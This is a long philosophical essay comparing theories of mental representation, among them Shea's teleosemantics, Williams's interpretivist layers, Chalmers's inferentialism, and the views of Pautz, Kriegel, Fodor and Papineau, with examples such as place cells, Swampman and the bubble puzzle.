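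Taking the signal to be about food also makes its errors match the animal's failures. It is then wrong on 60 of the 200 trips, the same 60 that bring no meal. If it were about shadows, it would be right on 50 of the failed trips and wrong on 10 of the successful ones. The match is perfect only because the example is so simple, since a real animal could be right about the food and still fail to get it.

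The signal's content is still partly indeterminate. The numbers would be the same if the signal meant that there was something worth swimming up for, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either content. Shea accepts this result for a similar system of his own, because the difference between the two contents does not affect how the system succeeds.

His system is a machine that moves along a line to a charging point, and it has four inner states instead of one. Suppose the charger is at 8 and the machine is at 3. One register, *r*, correlates with the machine's position. Another, *t*, correlates with the charger's position, because *t* varied at random until the machine happened to recharge, which fixed the value of *t*. The machine subtracts *r* from *t* to get a third state, the difference of 5. A fourth state sets the machine's speed in proportion to the difference, so that it stops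 when the difference reaches zero. If a fault now makes *r* read 2 too high, the machine will stop at 6. We can trace this failure to the false position in *r*, which led the machine to compute a false difference.

The states have different contents because the computation requires them to do different jobs. This helps to decide whether a state is about depth or retinal offset when someone sees Julesz's dots. On Shea's approach, a state that the brain uses to direct a reach could be about depth, while an earlier state from which the brain computes depth could be about the offset. We would have to know how the computation runs to say which states do which job.

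Neuroscientists already look for evidence of this kind. In one method, they ask people to choose between pictures that pay off at changing rates, and work out which computations could have produced the choices. They then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls from trial to trial with the quantities each computation requires, such as the expected reward. Shea admits that the method rests on some poorly supported assumptions. But the researchers are looking for correlations that explain how people perform a task, and on his theory such correlations give the brain's states their content.

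### The map in the rat's brain

A brain can use other links with the world besides correlation. Rats have place cells in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and each cell's firing correlates with the rat being in a particular spot in a box. These correlations alone don't give the rat a map, because a map also has to represent how places are related, and the cells aren't arranged in the brain the way the places are arranged in the box.

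Cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, perhaps because they fired in succession while the rat explored. When the rat rests, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken. Before it sets off, they fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take, often to somewhere it has found food. Current evidence suggests that rats plan with these sequences. Shea supposes, for simplicity, that the rat's brain runs through several and picks the one that reaches the food in the fewest steps, and that the rat then follows that route. The method works because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together.

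Shea calls this a structural correspondence, in which a relation among inner states mirrors a relation among things in the world. Such correspondences are even easier to find than correlations. He remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping or other, to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. But nobody could use the pebbles to find anything, so the Survey of India still had to make a map. Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if the system's processing responds to the inner relation, the outer relation matters to the system's task functions, and the correspondence helps explain how the system performs those functions.

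The alarm calls of vervet monkeys fail this test. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and we could define a relation among the calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call doesn't compare it with the other two, so the relation represents nothing. The rat does use the relation among its place cells. This use helps to explain how the rat reaches food from many starting points, and why food reinforced this way of getting there. On Shea's theory, the activation of one place cell by another represents that two places are near each other, and would do so even if the rat had no beliefs about the box.

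### Millikan, Neander and Dretske

Other philosophers derive content from function but disagree with Shea about which facts determine content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys their theories and compares what several imply about the frog that snaps at specks.

Ruth Millikan holds that a signal's content depends mainly on what uses the signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. In the frog, the mechanism that shoots out the tongue uses the signal, and this has helped frogs only when there was food in front of them. On Millikan's theory, the signal means that there is frog food there.

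Karen Neander works out the signal's content by looking at what produces it. Natural selection could favour the frog's visual system for responding to small, dark, moving things, but not for responding to nourishment, which the system has never been able to detect. So for Neander the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. On this view, a frog makes no visual error when it snaps at an inedible speck, but a brain-damaged frog does when it snaps at the experimenter's hand.

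Fred Dretske gave learning a central role. If an animal finds a peanut on the right whenever a light comes on, it learns to reach to the right when it sees the light. It does so because the light indicated a peanut, and its new inner state represents what the light indicated. But Dretske held strictly that a signal indicates something only if, given suitable background conditions, the signal makes that thing certain.

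These theories treat the pond animal differently. Millikan would say that its signal is about food, because food is what makes snapping worthwhile. Neander would say that it is about dimming and ripples, if natural selection built it to respond to those. The way the animal learned fits Dretske's theory, but food is there only 70 per cent of the time, so he would have to specify background conditions under which the signal never failed. Shea agrees with Millikan about the content, but his theory doesn't require the signal to be always right, or require him to find a user for each signal. He thinks finding one may be impossible in a brain whose areas send signals forward, backward and sideways. A single place cell, for example, has no obvious user, because its activity guides the rat only in combination with that of many others.

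Neander's answer has some support from vision science, where the usual theories hold that the visual system represents the surface features of things before anything more directly relevant to survival. Paul Pietroski makes a similar point with imaginary creatures called the kimu. Red things cause a brain state that the kimu enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favoured the brain state only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. But a kimu would go into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf if it met one.

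Shea's theory seems to have the same difficulty, since the absence of snorf directly explains why selection favoured the state. He could reply that the kimu also learn to climb because seeing red rewards them, which would make seeing something red another of their task functions. The state could then be about red, but it could still be about snorf too. For the frog, the choice between the two contents may depend on what we want to explain, since Neander's is more useful for explaining how a frog distinguishes one speck from another, and Shea's for explaining how it manages to eat.

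### Rifles and magnetic bacteria

If a correlation and a function were enough for content, some very simple devices would have it. Shea takes the example of a rifle's firing pin from the philosopher William Ramsey. The pin's movement correlates with a finger's movement on the trigger, and the rifle's makers designed it to. A theory like Millikan's, with design in place of natural selection, could treat the cartridge as the pin's user. The pin's movement would then mean that someone has pressed the trigger and that the cartridge should fire a bullet. But we can explain everything the rifle does by saying that the finger moves the trigger, the trigger moves the pin, the pin ignites the primer, and the propellant drives out the bullet. An explanation in terms of content would match this one step for step and add nothing.

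Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field and so direct them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can direct them upward instead and kill them. Dretske asked whether this was a natural case of misrepresentation. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they misrepresent its location, but if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they are accurate. On Shea's theory we don't have to choose, because the magnets represent nothing. We can fully explain the bacterium's movement by saying that the field turns it and it swims the way it is pointing.

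When someone reaches for a cup, many different patterns of light on the retina and sequences of muscle movements can end with their hand on the cup. We could describe each of these causal chains separately, but we would miss what they have in common, which is that states inside the person kept track of where the cup was. We are justified in attributing content to these states because it lets us state this pattern.

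The boundary is unlikely to be sharp, though, because robustness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plant that closes its flowers when the temperature changes. This outcome isn't robust, but it becomes just barely robust if the plant also responds to light. The plant would still need the right kind of inner mechanism for Shea to credit it with content. Some critics think his requirements are still too weak, and others think the boundary he draws doesn't matter for explanation.

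### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect physical replica of himself that came into existence by chance. Swampman would talk like Davidson and fool his friends, but he would have no history of selection or learning. If content depends on such a history, Swampman has no thoughts when he appears, and the states of his visual system aren't about anything. Many people find this very hard to believe. But it doesn't support Davidson's version of the whole-first view, because his theory also makes content depend on history and so leaves Swampman without thoughts.

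Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. In 1700 anyone could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, such water was never possible. Content may also have a hidden nature, and that nature may be historical. David Papineau, who also defends teleosemantics, replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible creature can't refute it. But if content could exist without any history of selection, it is hard to see how content could simply *be* a matter of such a history.

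Shea replies that content is supposed to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. Suppose lightning creates two swamp monkeys, one of which reaches for the grapes it sees while the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong, so there is no success or failure for content to explain. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, its reaching has helped to keep it alive and has been reinforced by food. The reaching then has a task function, and the monkey's inner states begin to have content. Because learning and survival can produce task functions within a single life, Swampman would acquire contents soon after he started to deal with the world, whereas if content required evolution, he could live a long and busy life without representing anything.

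Swampman's first few minutes are still a problem. A physiologist could predict his first reach by the same methods she would use for Davidson's, and Shea grants that this suggests they share some property at that moment. Shea replies that predicting a movement isn't the same as explaining a success. He could avoid the problem by counting outcomes that *would* help Swampman survive, but almost anything would help in some circumstances, and a future benefit can't explain why Swampman is reaching now.

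Consciousness makes the case harder. Many philosophers think that a person's experience depends only on the present state of their body. If so, Swampman could have a sensation of red as soon as he appeared, and it would then seem to him that something was red, which looks like a state with content but no history. Shea's theory covers only states whose content doesn't depend on consciousness, so he can set this problem aside, but anyone extending the theory to the whole mind would have to solve it.

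### Does the theory presuppose what it explains?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system comes to have its first representations, and argues that the leading theories of content all begin with a system that already has some. Wu objects to teleosemantics' reliance on use, but not to its reliance on natural selection, which doesn't require content. On teleosemantic theories, a state is eligible for content only if the rest of the system uses it in the right way, and Wu thinks this means using it as a representation. Wu makes the same objection to Shea's theory, because it requires a state to belong to a suitable architecture. Wu expects any explanation of how the system came to have that architecture to presuppose a further architecture, and so on.

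Wu thinks that theories of content can't explain the first representation because they assume that representation already exists. In the same way, we can't explain how the first replicator appeared by assuming that replication was already going on. Every theory starts from something it doesn't explain, and Wu accepts that this is not a fault in itself. Genetics, for example, explained heredity by genes long before anyone knew their chemistry.

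Whether Shea makes it depends on whether we can describe the organisation he requires without mentioning content. For the pond animal, it seems we can. Before it had learned anything, its signal came on when the light dimmed or a ripple arrived, and food was more often overhead at those times. The animal snapped at random. When it snapped while the signal was on, it usually got food, and this strengthened a connection inside it. A creature could have any one of these features without representing anything, but on Shea's theory the signal is about food once they are all in place. Nothing inside the animal has to understand the signal. Shea makes the same point about honeybees, which follow another bee's dance to nectar. They don't have to know what the dance means and need only a disposition to fly to the corresponding place.

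Wu anticipates an answer like this and replies that a physical description doesn't explain why the states count as representations. Shea would say that they count because they explain success and failure in the way that representations do. If representation takes more than this, Shea's conditions are too weak rather than circular. Wu's definition does seem to require more, since a system must be sensitive to what its states are about, and its own organisation must register when they are wrong. The pond animal's signal affects the animal only through its physical properties, as Shea thinks all vehicles do, and when the signal is wrong, the animal may register only the lack of a meal.

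Shea doesn't explain how the first animals that could learn came to exist, and Wu is right that a complete account of the origin of representation would have to do so. But even if the objection succeeded, it wouldn't follow that beliefs and desires come first. Wu thinks these theories presuppose an organisation in which states guide behaviour, and a honeybee might have that without believing or wanting anything.

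## The view that there are two kinds of content with two sources

A theory that explains what a rat's place cells are about may not explain what a person's beliefs are about. At the front of his book, Shea quotes the philosopher Martin Davies, who thought that "huffing and puffing with correlation and function" might account for subdoxastic states, those below the level of belief, but probably wouldn't work for beliefs. Shea shares Davies's hope about subdoxastic states and much of his doubt about beliefs. He expects beliefs, desires and conscious states to need a different theory, and perhaps more than one.

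Beliefs are difficult for a theory that explains content by function because they can be false when everything in the believer's head is working as it should. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a summary of his book, gives the example of Sally, who believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but then it falls. Desires raise the same difficulty. Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it, but only because he has so little influence. If a state is about whatever it has the function of being caused by, Sally's belief can't be about tomorrow's wall, since nothing that happens tomorrow can cause a belief today. A supporter of teleosemantics can look for a more complicated function to cover such cases. The alternative is to let function fix the content of simpler states and find another source for the content of belief.

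### What may be different about a person's thoughts

In his last chapter, Shea returns to the features he had set aside: consciousness, justification, reason-giving and sentence-like structure. He considers how features like these might change the way a state gets its content.

Consciousness might make history irrelevant to content, as in the case of Swampman, if what an experience is like determines what it represents. But content might instead determine what the experience is like, and then a theory of content would help explain consciousness.

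Reasoning might matter because people use concepts to draw conclusions and can revise those conclusions. Shea describes someone who sees a brown, furry animal of a certain shape and thinks it is a dog. Their readiness to do this carries information about what dogs look like, even if they have never put it into words. They also believe it is safe to leave a docile dog alone with a small child. When they become a parent and hear about docile dogs attacking children, they think again and give up the belief. They could also retrain the way they recognise dogs, but that is a different process from deliberation. If conscious deliberation plays a special role in changing explicit beliefs, it may also play one in determining what those beliefs are about.

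Other people might also help fix the content of a belief. If that content depends on what a word means, it depends on how a community uses the word and passes it on. Shea allows that different sources might fix the content of different beliefs. A person can believe for months that Lima is the capital of Peru without thinking about it. Shea suggests that the content of this standing belief may depend on interpretation, while the content of a passing thought about Lima does not.

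Shea can accept several sources of content because he never looked for just one. Even below the level of belief, his two kinds of link with the world and four sources of function combine into eight sufficient conditions for content. These conditions have only a family resemblance, and he could add another for belief with little change to his theory. But he doesn't say what it would be, and he says he doesn't know whether even the outline of his theory would carry over to beliefs.

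### Williams's three layers

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, does offer a theory of belief. He explains representation in three layers, first perception and action, then belief and desire, and finally public language.

Williams needs only causes and functions to explain content in the bottom layer. He illustrates this with a thermostat whose sensor is a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms. The thermostat can keep the room at a constant temperature partly because each amount of bending corresponds to a certain range of temperatures. Each amount of bending therefore has the function of being produced by temperatures in that range, and represents a temperature in that range. Shea would probably disagree about the thermostat, for the same reason that he denies content to a rifle's firing pin. Williams applies this account to human perception, including Sally's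 perception of the tomato, and follows Neander in the details. States that control movement work in reverse, and represent the movements that they have the function of producing.

Williams uses interpretation to explain the contents of Sally's beliefs and desires, which lie between perception and movement. Their correct contents are the ones that make her most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, imagines that an enemy throws a rock at her and she steps aside. Presumably she believed that the rock was coming toward her and didn't want it to hit her. But a perverse interpreter could say that she believed it was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that stepping aside would make it turn round. Stepping aside makes sense on either interpretation, but on the perverse one she ignored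 good evidence that the rock was approaching, since her visual system was in a state whose function is to be caused by something approaching.

Lewis would have rejected the perverse interpretation too, but he couldn't easily say which physical facts were Sally's evidence. Williams can appeal to the content of her perceptions, which he has already explained without mentioning her beliefs.

Williams also relies on facts about when evidence justifies a belief, and when beliefs and desires justify an action, which he doesn't get from physics or biology. Felappi, in *The Metaphysics of Representation by J. Robert G. Williams*, points out that combining these norms with teleosemantics may please neither side. People who like teleosemantics usually like it because it builds content out of causes and functions alone, so they may object to the norms. People who are happy to start from norms have less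 reason to want teleosemantics. Felappi adds that Williams mainly wants to show one consistent way representation could arise in a world that had none to begin with. Williams may have done that, but a naturalist will still want an account of justification in natural terms, which he doesn't provide.

The top layer is public language. Speakers of English say "Grass is green" only if they believe that grass is green, and hearers who trust them come to believe it too. Conventions like this connect the sentences people actually use with the contents of their beliefs. The simplest set of rules that fits those sentences then gives a meaning to all the others. When two people share a word, we also have a reason to assign the same content to the concepts they express with it. But on Williams's view, language always gets its content from thought.

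### The bubble puzzle

Sally can see and touch only a small part of the world, but she has beliefs about the rest of it. If we draw a bubble around everything she will ever perceive or affect, the contents of her perceptions and movements all concern what is inside it. Those contents therefore seem to leave her thoughts about the outside open to reinterpretation. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, calls this the bubble puzzle.

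Suppose she believes that tomatoes grow beyond the mountains, where she will never go. One of her inner symbols seems to stand for tomatoes, but an interpreter could say that it stands for anything that is either a tomato inside the bubble or a stone outside it. When she picks a tomato in front of her, the bent interpretation gives the same result as the ordinary one. They differ only in that, on the bent interpretation, she believes there are stones beyond the mountains. Her beliefs are as consistent as before, and her actions suit her desires just as well. The mud interpretation failed because she had evidence of a tomato and none of mud, but nothing she sees can show whether her symbol stands for distant tomatoes or distant stones.

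Williams proposes to exclude the bent interpretation by requiring that she reason well. Every tomato she has eaten was juicy, so she concludes that the tomatoes beyond the mountains are juicy too. This is a sensible generalisation on the ordinary interpretation, but on the bent one she has concluded from the juiciness of tomatoes that some distant stones are juicy. Structural norms can't distinguish the two interpretations, so Williams needs norms of substantive rationality, such as the norms for learning from evidence.

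Imogen Dickie objected that on this view, Sally can think about definite things only if the world happens to suit her way of reasoning. She imagined a world in which a demon hits balls with a tennis racquet and happens to send the red ones upward. Colour doesn't explain how anything moves there, so giving Sally's concept of red a bent meaning seems to make her reasoning no worse. Yet she can surely still see a red ball and think about it. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that "all red balls turn upward" is a good explanation of what Sally has seen, although it is false. She reasoned well from misleading evidence, and she would have reasoned badly if her concept had the bent meaning.

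### Could perception solve the puzzle alone?

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers accuses Williams of overkill. Williams allows himself the contents of perception, a large resource, but hardly uses them to explain the contents of concepts such as red. Chalmers thinks perceptual contents could solve the bubble puzzle without norms of good reasoning.

Suppose that Sally's bubble extends 100 metres from her. She can see that two things are a metre apart. If her concept of being a metre apart gets its content from these perceptions, she can chain it together 200 times to think about things 200 metres away, and her thought has a definite content even though she can't see that far. Colours work similarly. Sally sees a particular shade of red, takes her experience at face value, and judges that the thing in front of her is that shade. Chalmers calls this step endorsement. An interpreter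 who had to preserve content whenever Sally endorses a perception could fix her concepts of colour and distance inside the bubble, and she could then use them to think about things outside it.

Chalmers also doubts that norms of learning and morality help determine content at all. We can easily imagine people with no morals, and we can interpret them when we meet them. It is only a little harder to imagine someone who doesn't learn from experience. But if someone accepted that it was raining, and that if it was raining the ground was wet, and still refused to conclude that the ground was wet, we would struggle to say what they believed. This suggests that deduction matters more to content than learning does. It doesn't refute Williams, though, because he says only that the correct interpretation makes a person as rational as possible, and for some people that may not be very rational.

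Williams's main reply concerns the parts of a perception. In his theory, function fixes the content of a whole perceptual state, for instance that a red, round thing is there. Chalmers needs the components of the state to have contents too, such as a component that stands for being a metre apart. Williams tries out a natural way to supply these contents, on which a component *w* stands for the relation *S* if the function of *w* is to be produced by some *x* that stands in *S* to some *y*.

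To see the trouble, suppose that *S* is the relation of being a metre apart. Take a rule *f* that pairs each object with another, so that it takes the oak to the pine and the elm to the ash. Now define a new relation *S\** so that, necessarily,

*x* stands in *S* to *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) stands in *S\** to *f*(*y*).

If the oak is a metre from the elm, the pine stands in *S\** to the ash, however far apart they are. These two conditions hold in exactly the same circumstances. So if the function of *w* is to be produced by something's being a metre from something, its function is also to be produced by something's standing in *S\** to something. We could deny this only if conditions that necessarily hold together could differ in their causal role or function, and Williams doesn't want to assume that.

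The bubble also causes a problem for the theory of perception. Take a relation that is the same as being a metre apart inside the bubble but different outside it. The function of a perceptual state comes from its history, and we can widen the bubble to include everything that Sally's ancestors ever met. Both relations then fit every event that gave the state its function, so a theory of function can't use that history to distinguish them, even though they don't necessarily hold together.

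Someone who agrees with Chalmers could reply that a biologist would cite distance, not the bent relation, to explain how the ancestors survived, and that the better explanation determines the function. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on a preference for explanations that use unbent relations. Williams relies on the same preference when he says that Sally reasons well, so the disagreement is partly about where to apply it. Williams describes the disagreement as a choice between a richer theory of perception and a thinner one that leaves more for rationality to settle.

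### Inference instead of interpretation

Chalmers also thinks that Williams's theory is close to inferentialism, the view that a symbol gets its content from its role in inference. For example, an inner symbol means "and" if a thinker who accepts two sentences will accept them joined by that symbol, and a thinker who accepts the joined sentence will accept each part. On the version Chalmers prefers, a symbol has whatever content makes its key inferences valid. Williams himself explains logical concepts by their roles in inference, and he explains the concept of moral wrongness by the way people move from judging that an act is wrong to blaming whoever did it.

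Inference connects thoughts with other thoughts, so inference alone can't connect them with the world. Chalmers therefore proposes a two-tiered inferentialism. In the lower tier, basic concepts get their content from something other than inference, such as perception. All other concepts get their content from their inferential links to the basic concepts and to each other.

*Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, by Chalmers, explains why two-tier views became popular. Work on naturalising content stalled in the mid-1990s because no single theory looked plausible for every mental state. Causal and teleological theories were promising for perception but seemed hopeless for concepts such as democracy. Theories based on interpretation or inference did better with democracy but left too many contents indeterminate. Neander and Shea then limited their theories to simpler states, and Williams and Pautz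 added accounts of belief on top of a theory of perception. Having two tiers can also help with Pautz's puzzle about Sally's symbol for "plus". If the lower tier includes the concepts of an integer and of the next integer, we can define addition from them.

An inferentialist has to say which inferences determine a concept's content. People who think that someone is a bachelor may infer that he is unmarried and untidy, but only the first inference seems relevant to what "bachelor" means. Chalmers would like to count the inferences that people can justify without evidence from experience. But whether people can justify an inference this way seems to depend on what the concepts already mean, so the explanation may be circular. He suggests looking for psychological signs, such as whether someone finds an inference compelling without basing it on anything else. He calls this an open research programme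 and regards the circularity as the most serious objection to his view.

Williams says he avoids this difficulty because he needs no general rule for picking out a concept's key inferences. He doesn't know of one for "cat", "game" or "carburettor", much less for the concepts of an octopus. Instead, he looks for the interpretation that makes a thinker most rational overall. For tidy concepts such as "and", this gives the same results as inferentialism, and for messy ones he can still make approximate predictions. That is an advantage, but he needs an account of rationality that doesn't presuppose content. Chalmers thinks validity is easier to explain without norms than rationality is.

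Chalmers does not expect to naturalise the lower tier completely either. He suspects that some of our basic concepts depend on direct acquaintance with the qualities we experience, which he doubts we can explain in causal or biological terms.

### Experience and hidden workings

Pautz agrees with Williams that interpreting beliefs requires something to start from, but thinks Williams starts in the wrong place. When Sally sees the tomato, it looks to her as though something round and reddish is there. Pautz argues that any experience that felt like this would have to have that content. He also thinks that neuroscience and psychophysics strongly support the view that what her experience is like depends only on her internal state, which is to say that it is narrow. If so, her experience has a narrow content, which she would have in that state whatever her history. He finds it plausible that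 she has a reason to believe that a round thing is there because one appears to be there, not because of what caused states like hers in the past.

In reply, Williams imagines a duplicate of Sally who comes into existence by chance, in a world where nothing else has ever lived. He accepts for the sake of argument that her experience would be like Sally's, but denies that it would have any content or give her a reason to believe anything. Following the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, he holds that only a system with the function of producing true beliefs can have such reasons, and the duplicate has no functions. He admits that the opposite intuition is hard to resist. But it is just as hard to resist thinking that something red is *supposed* to cause her reddish experience, and anyone who derives functions from history has to reject that thought too. The reply is consistent, but it requires readers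 to accept more than Shea's treatment of Swampman did. Shea could leave conscious experience aside, whereas Williams's theory starts with perception, and he says that he has no theory of experience to offer.

Pautz's other objection concerns the inner states that link experience to action. In his book, Williams required a separate inner state for each belief, partly to avoid crediting Blockhead with beliefs. Pautz imagines an early human who meets this requirement, and a twin with the same experiences and dispositions whose brain is a network that nobody could divide into separate beliefs. If you switched between the two arrangements every hour, you wouldn't notice. Yet Williams's requirement implies that you would lose all your beliefs every other hour, which is hard to accept. Pautz makes the same point with a twin who has no brain and whose experiences directly cause his movements.

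Williams gives up the requirement. He now says we should interpret each creature in the way that suits how it thinks. If it thinks in something like sentences, we assign contents to the word-like parts of its states, and if it thinks in something like maps, we interpret the maps. Among interpretations of the appropriate type, the correct one is still the one that makes the creature most rational.

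Williams doesn't accept Pautz's broader claim that belief depends only on surface facts, such as a person's experiences, conscious actions and the sentences they accept. He imagines a creature that shares all of these with Sally but works by a giant look-up table. Unlike the original Blockhead, it has experiences, but Williams thinks it would still be "as dumb as a toaster", and so wouldn't have Sally's beliefs. Pautz could reply that the creature differs from Sally on the surface, because her conscious thoughts lead to one another in ways that the creature's don't. But he would then have to describe those links without mentioning anything hidden, and Williams doubts that would be easy.

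Another case from Pautz suggests the opposite. Your inner symbols for red and green swap places throughout your mind for ten seconds, but your experiences, your behaviour and everything you would say stay the same. It seems absurd that you believed for those ten seconds that tomatoes looked green. Yet Williams interprets inner symbols by what makes sense of them overall, and even his revised theory seems to imply that you did. The two cases may be compatible. Perhaps a creature's hidden organisation can affect whether it has beliefs, while which symbol does which job at a given moment doesn't affect what it believes. If so, belief depends on the parts of a mind in a way that doesn't involve what those parts are about.

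### Kriegel's division

Uriah Kriegel puts the boundary somewhere else. *Personal Level Representation* describes the usual picture of mental representation as a combination of three claims:

- Representation is a relation between two things, the state that represents and what it represents.
- The relation is probably a matter of carrying information, perhaps with function added to deal with difficult cases.
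- We have grounds for positing representations only from the outside, because they help to explain something.

Kriegel accepts this picture for subpersonal states, but argues that it is wrong in principle for the representations of persons. It suits the disparity state well, because scientists posit that state to explain depth perception and nobody has to be aware of it. The picture is less convincing for the woman's thought that her cup is near. She doesn't need to posit that thought to explain her own behaviour, because she can notice that she is having it. A relation between only two things also doesn't include anyone *to* whom the cup seems near.

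Williams and Kriegel therefore seem to disagree about seeing. Williams treats Sally's seeing a tomato like the bending of the thermostat's strip, and changes his account only when he reaches belief. But seeing a tomato is something Sally does, so on Kriegel's division the usual picture shouldn't apply to it. If Kriegel is right, the lower tier can cover the processing that leads to perception, but not perception itself. Williams would then need another source for the evidence from which he interprets beliefs.

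### How the two tiers fit together

All these theories face the two-tier problem, which is to explain why "content" is the right name both for what function determines and for what interpretation or inference determines, how content passes from the lower tier to the upper one, and whether the lower tier helps determine what people believe.

The word "content" might simply be ambiguous, like "bank". Felappi says that all of Williams's layers involve aboutness, but anyone who suspects that "content" is ambiguous will suspect the same of "about". An explanation that uses both kinds of content is more convincing evidence against ambiguity. Suppose that the tea drinker's visual system represents her cup as nearer than it is. She believes that it is nearer, and her hand closes on air. We explain the miss by her false belief, and the false belief by her inaccurate perception. This explanation works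 only if the perception and the belief are wrong about the same thing in the same sense. Each has content because the world must be a certain way for it to be correct. Different facts can give the perception and the belief that property, just as two people can both own their houses although one bought hers and the other inherited his.

Shea warns against explaining how content passes upward by saying that beliefs pick up the contents of lower states and use them. If another process starts to use a subpersonal state, some of the relations that gave the state its content may no longer matter, so the content won't automatically go with it. Williams doesn't need it to, because on his view Sally's perception gives her a reason, and the correct interpretation credits her with a belief that responds to that reason. Endorsement, as Chalmers describes it, does preserve content, but only because an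 interpreter has to respect the link between the perception and the judgement.

Both still have to say which lower states can affect belief in this way. The disparity state has a function, like seeing, but it gives the tea drinker no reason to believe anything about retinal offsets. Pautz can say that only conscious experience provides reasons. Williams needs another answer, and one of his examples suggests one. A creature without language watches sheep go into a pen, remembers each of them, and closes the gate after the eleventh. Its judgement that there are eleven sheep combines with its desire for exactly eleven, a desire that would change if the flock grew. Pautz's hidden detector of sand grains, by contrast, only makes Sally scratch her head. So perhaps a state provides the whole creature with evidence if it can contribute to many different judgements that can guide different actions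 as the creature's desires change. This criterion is close to the inferential integration by which Stich distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, and it doesn't presuppose any particular content.

Williams uses the sheep to answer a different objection. Pautz thinks that no ordinary human without language could believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. In his view, we can believe such things only by accepting sentences that already mean them, so some beliefs get their content from language. Williams replies that a creature with a vastly better memory could count millions of things the way the shepherd counts eleven sheep, without words. But if Pautz is right, a complete theory needs a third source of content and must reverse the order of Williams's top two layers for some beliefs.

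The lower tier helps to fix Sally's beliefs by giving her perception content, even if that content can't settle what she thinks about the land beyond the mountains. Chalmers's charge of overkill suggests that this tier might be unnecessary, since Williams leaves so much to rationality. But what it is rational for Sally to believe depends on her evidence. Suppose the function of her visual state had been to be caused by brown lumps instead of red, round things. She would then have had evidence of something like mud, and the mud interpretation would have been much harder to reject.

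The same argument doesn't apply to every state inside her. An interpreter who knew what Sally perceived could work out her beliefs about depth without knowing that anything in her brain represented retinal offsets. Shea welcomes this independence because a theory of subpersonal content then doesn't also have to explain belief. A vision scientist would still need to refer to the offsets to explain why a flat pattern of dots looks deep to her.

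## The view that one account covers both levels

If a single account explained the content of both disparity states and beliefs, nobody would have to connect two kinds of content. Some philosophers look for such an account by working out what gives simple inner states their content, then trying to extend that explanation to beliefs about politics or the stars. Others take the method we use to interpret a whole person and apply it to the person's parts.

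### Fodor's inner sentences

Fodor took the upward route. In 1975 he wrote, in a passage that Drayson quotes, that having an attitude is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* turns this idea into a formula, which for belief comes to this:

X believes that *p* if and only if X has an inner symbol S such that X believes\* S, and S means that *p*.

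The asterisk marks a relation between a thinker and a symbol, in which the symbol plays the role of a belief. We can describe that role without knowing what the symbol means, so we also need a theory of meaning.

Fodor's theory of meaning was causal. Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* that by 1994 he had given up narrow content and relied on the information that symbols carry about the world. He dealt with the disjunction problem by proposing that some causal links depend on others. A cow on a dark night sets off someone's "horse" symbol only because horses set it off. If horses stopped setting it off, cows that look like horses would stop too. But if the person learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still set it off. So the symbol means horse, and applying it to the cow is an error.

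This theory is stated in terms of symbols and causes, not persons, so it could also apply to states of the visual system. Fodor thought the mind's highest-level computational states may well correspond to beliefs and desires, while many lower-level operations correspond to nothing a person does. But Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, quotes him as seeing no reason for cognitive psychologists to care about the difference between what an organism does and what its nervous system does.

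Fodor's theory, however, awkwardly implies that the disparity state is about offsets between the retinal images, even if the brain uses the state to guide a reach. A near cup sets off the state only by producing an offset, so if offsets stopped setting it off, near cups would too. But offsets set it off even when nothing is near, as Julesz's dots did. The "horse" symbol avoids this problem because a horse can set it off through sight, sound or a friend's report, and these routes share no single sensory pattern. Many parts of the brain have only one source of information, so a causal theory may suit beliefs about horses better than the simple states it was supposed to start from.

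### Beliefs with functions

Teleosemantics also starts with the parts and works up to the whole. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, follows Millikan in looking at what uses a state instead of what causes it. Suppose a mechanism responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the mechanism's purpose is to achieve a result E. Then R represents whatever condition ensures that B achieves E. Papineau applies this rule to both simple detectors and beliefs.

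| State | What uses it | What the user is for | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of an edge detector | A mechanism that builds representations of whole objects | Representing objects correctly | There is an edge here |
| Belief about a glass | Thirst | Getting water into the body | The glass contains water |
| Belief about a bay | A desire to catch lobsters | Catching lobsters | There are lobsters in the bay |

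A belief can serve many desires, whereas an edge detector may have only one user. The belief about the glass might help someone quench her thirst now and put out a candle later. Its content is the condition under which the actions it leads to satisfy whichever desires are active.

This rule gives a belief its content only if the desires already have theirs. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau (1993) compares relying only on the link between true beliefs and satisfied desires to solving one equation with two unknowns. If Sally's beliefs and desires are about tomatoes, her actions will satisfy her desires when her beliefs are true, but the same holds if her beliefs and desires are about mud. So Papineau explains desires first. On his account, a desire is for the result that selection favoured it for producing. Sally's desire is therefore not for mud, because it did not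 spread among her ancestors by getting them mud.

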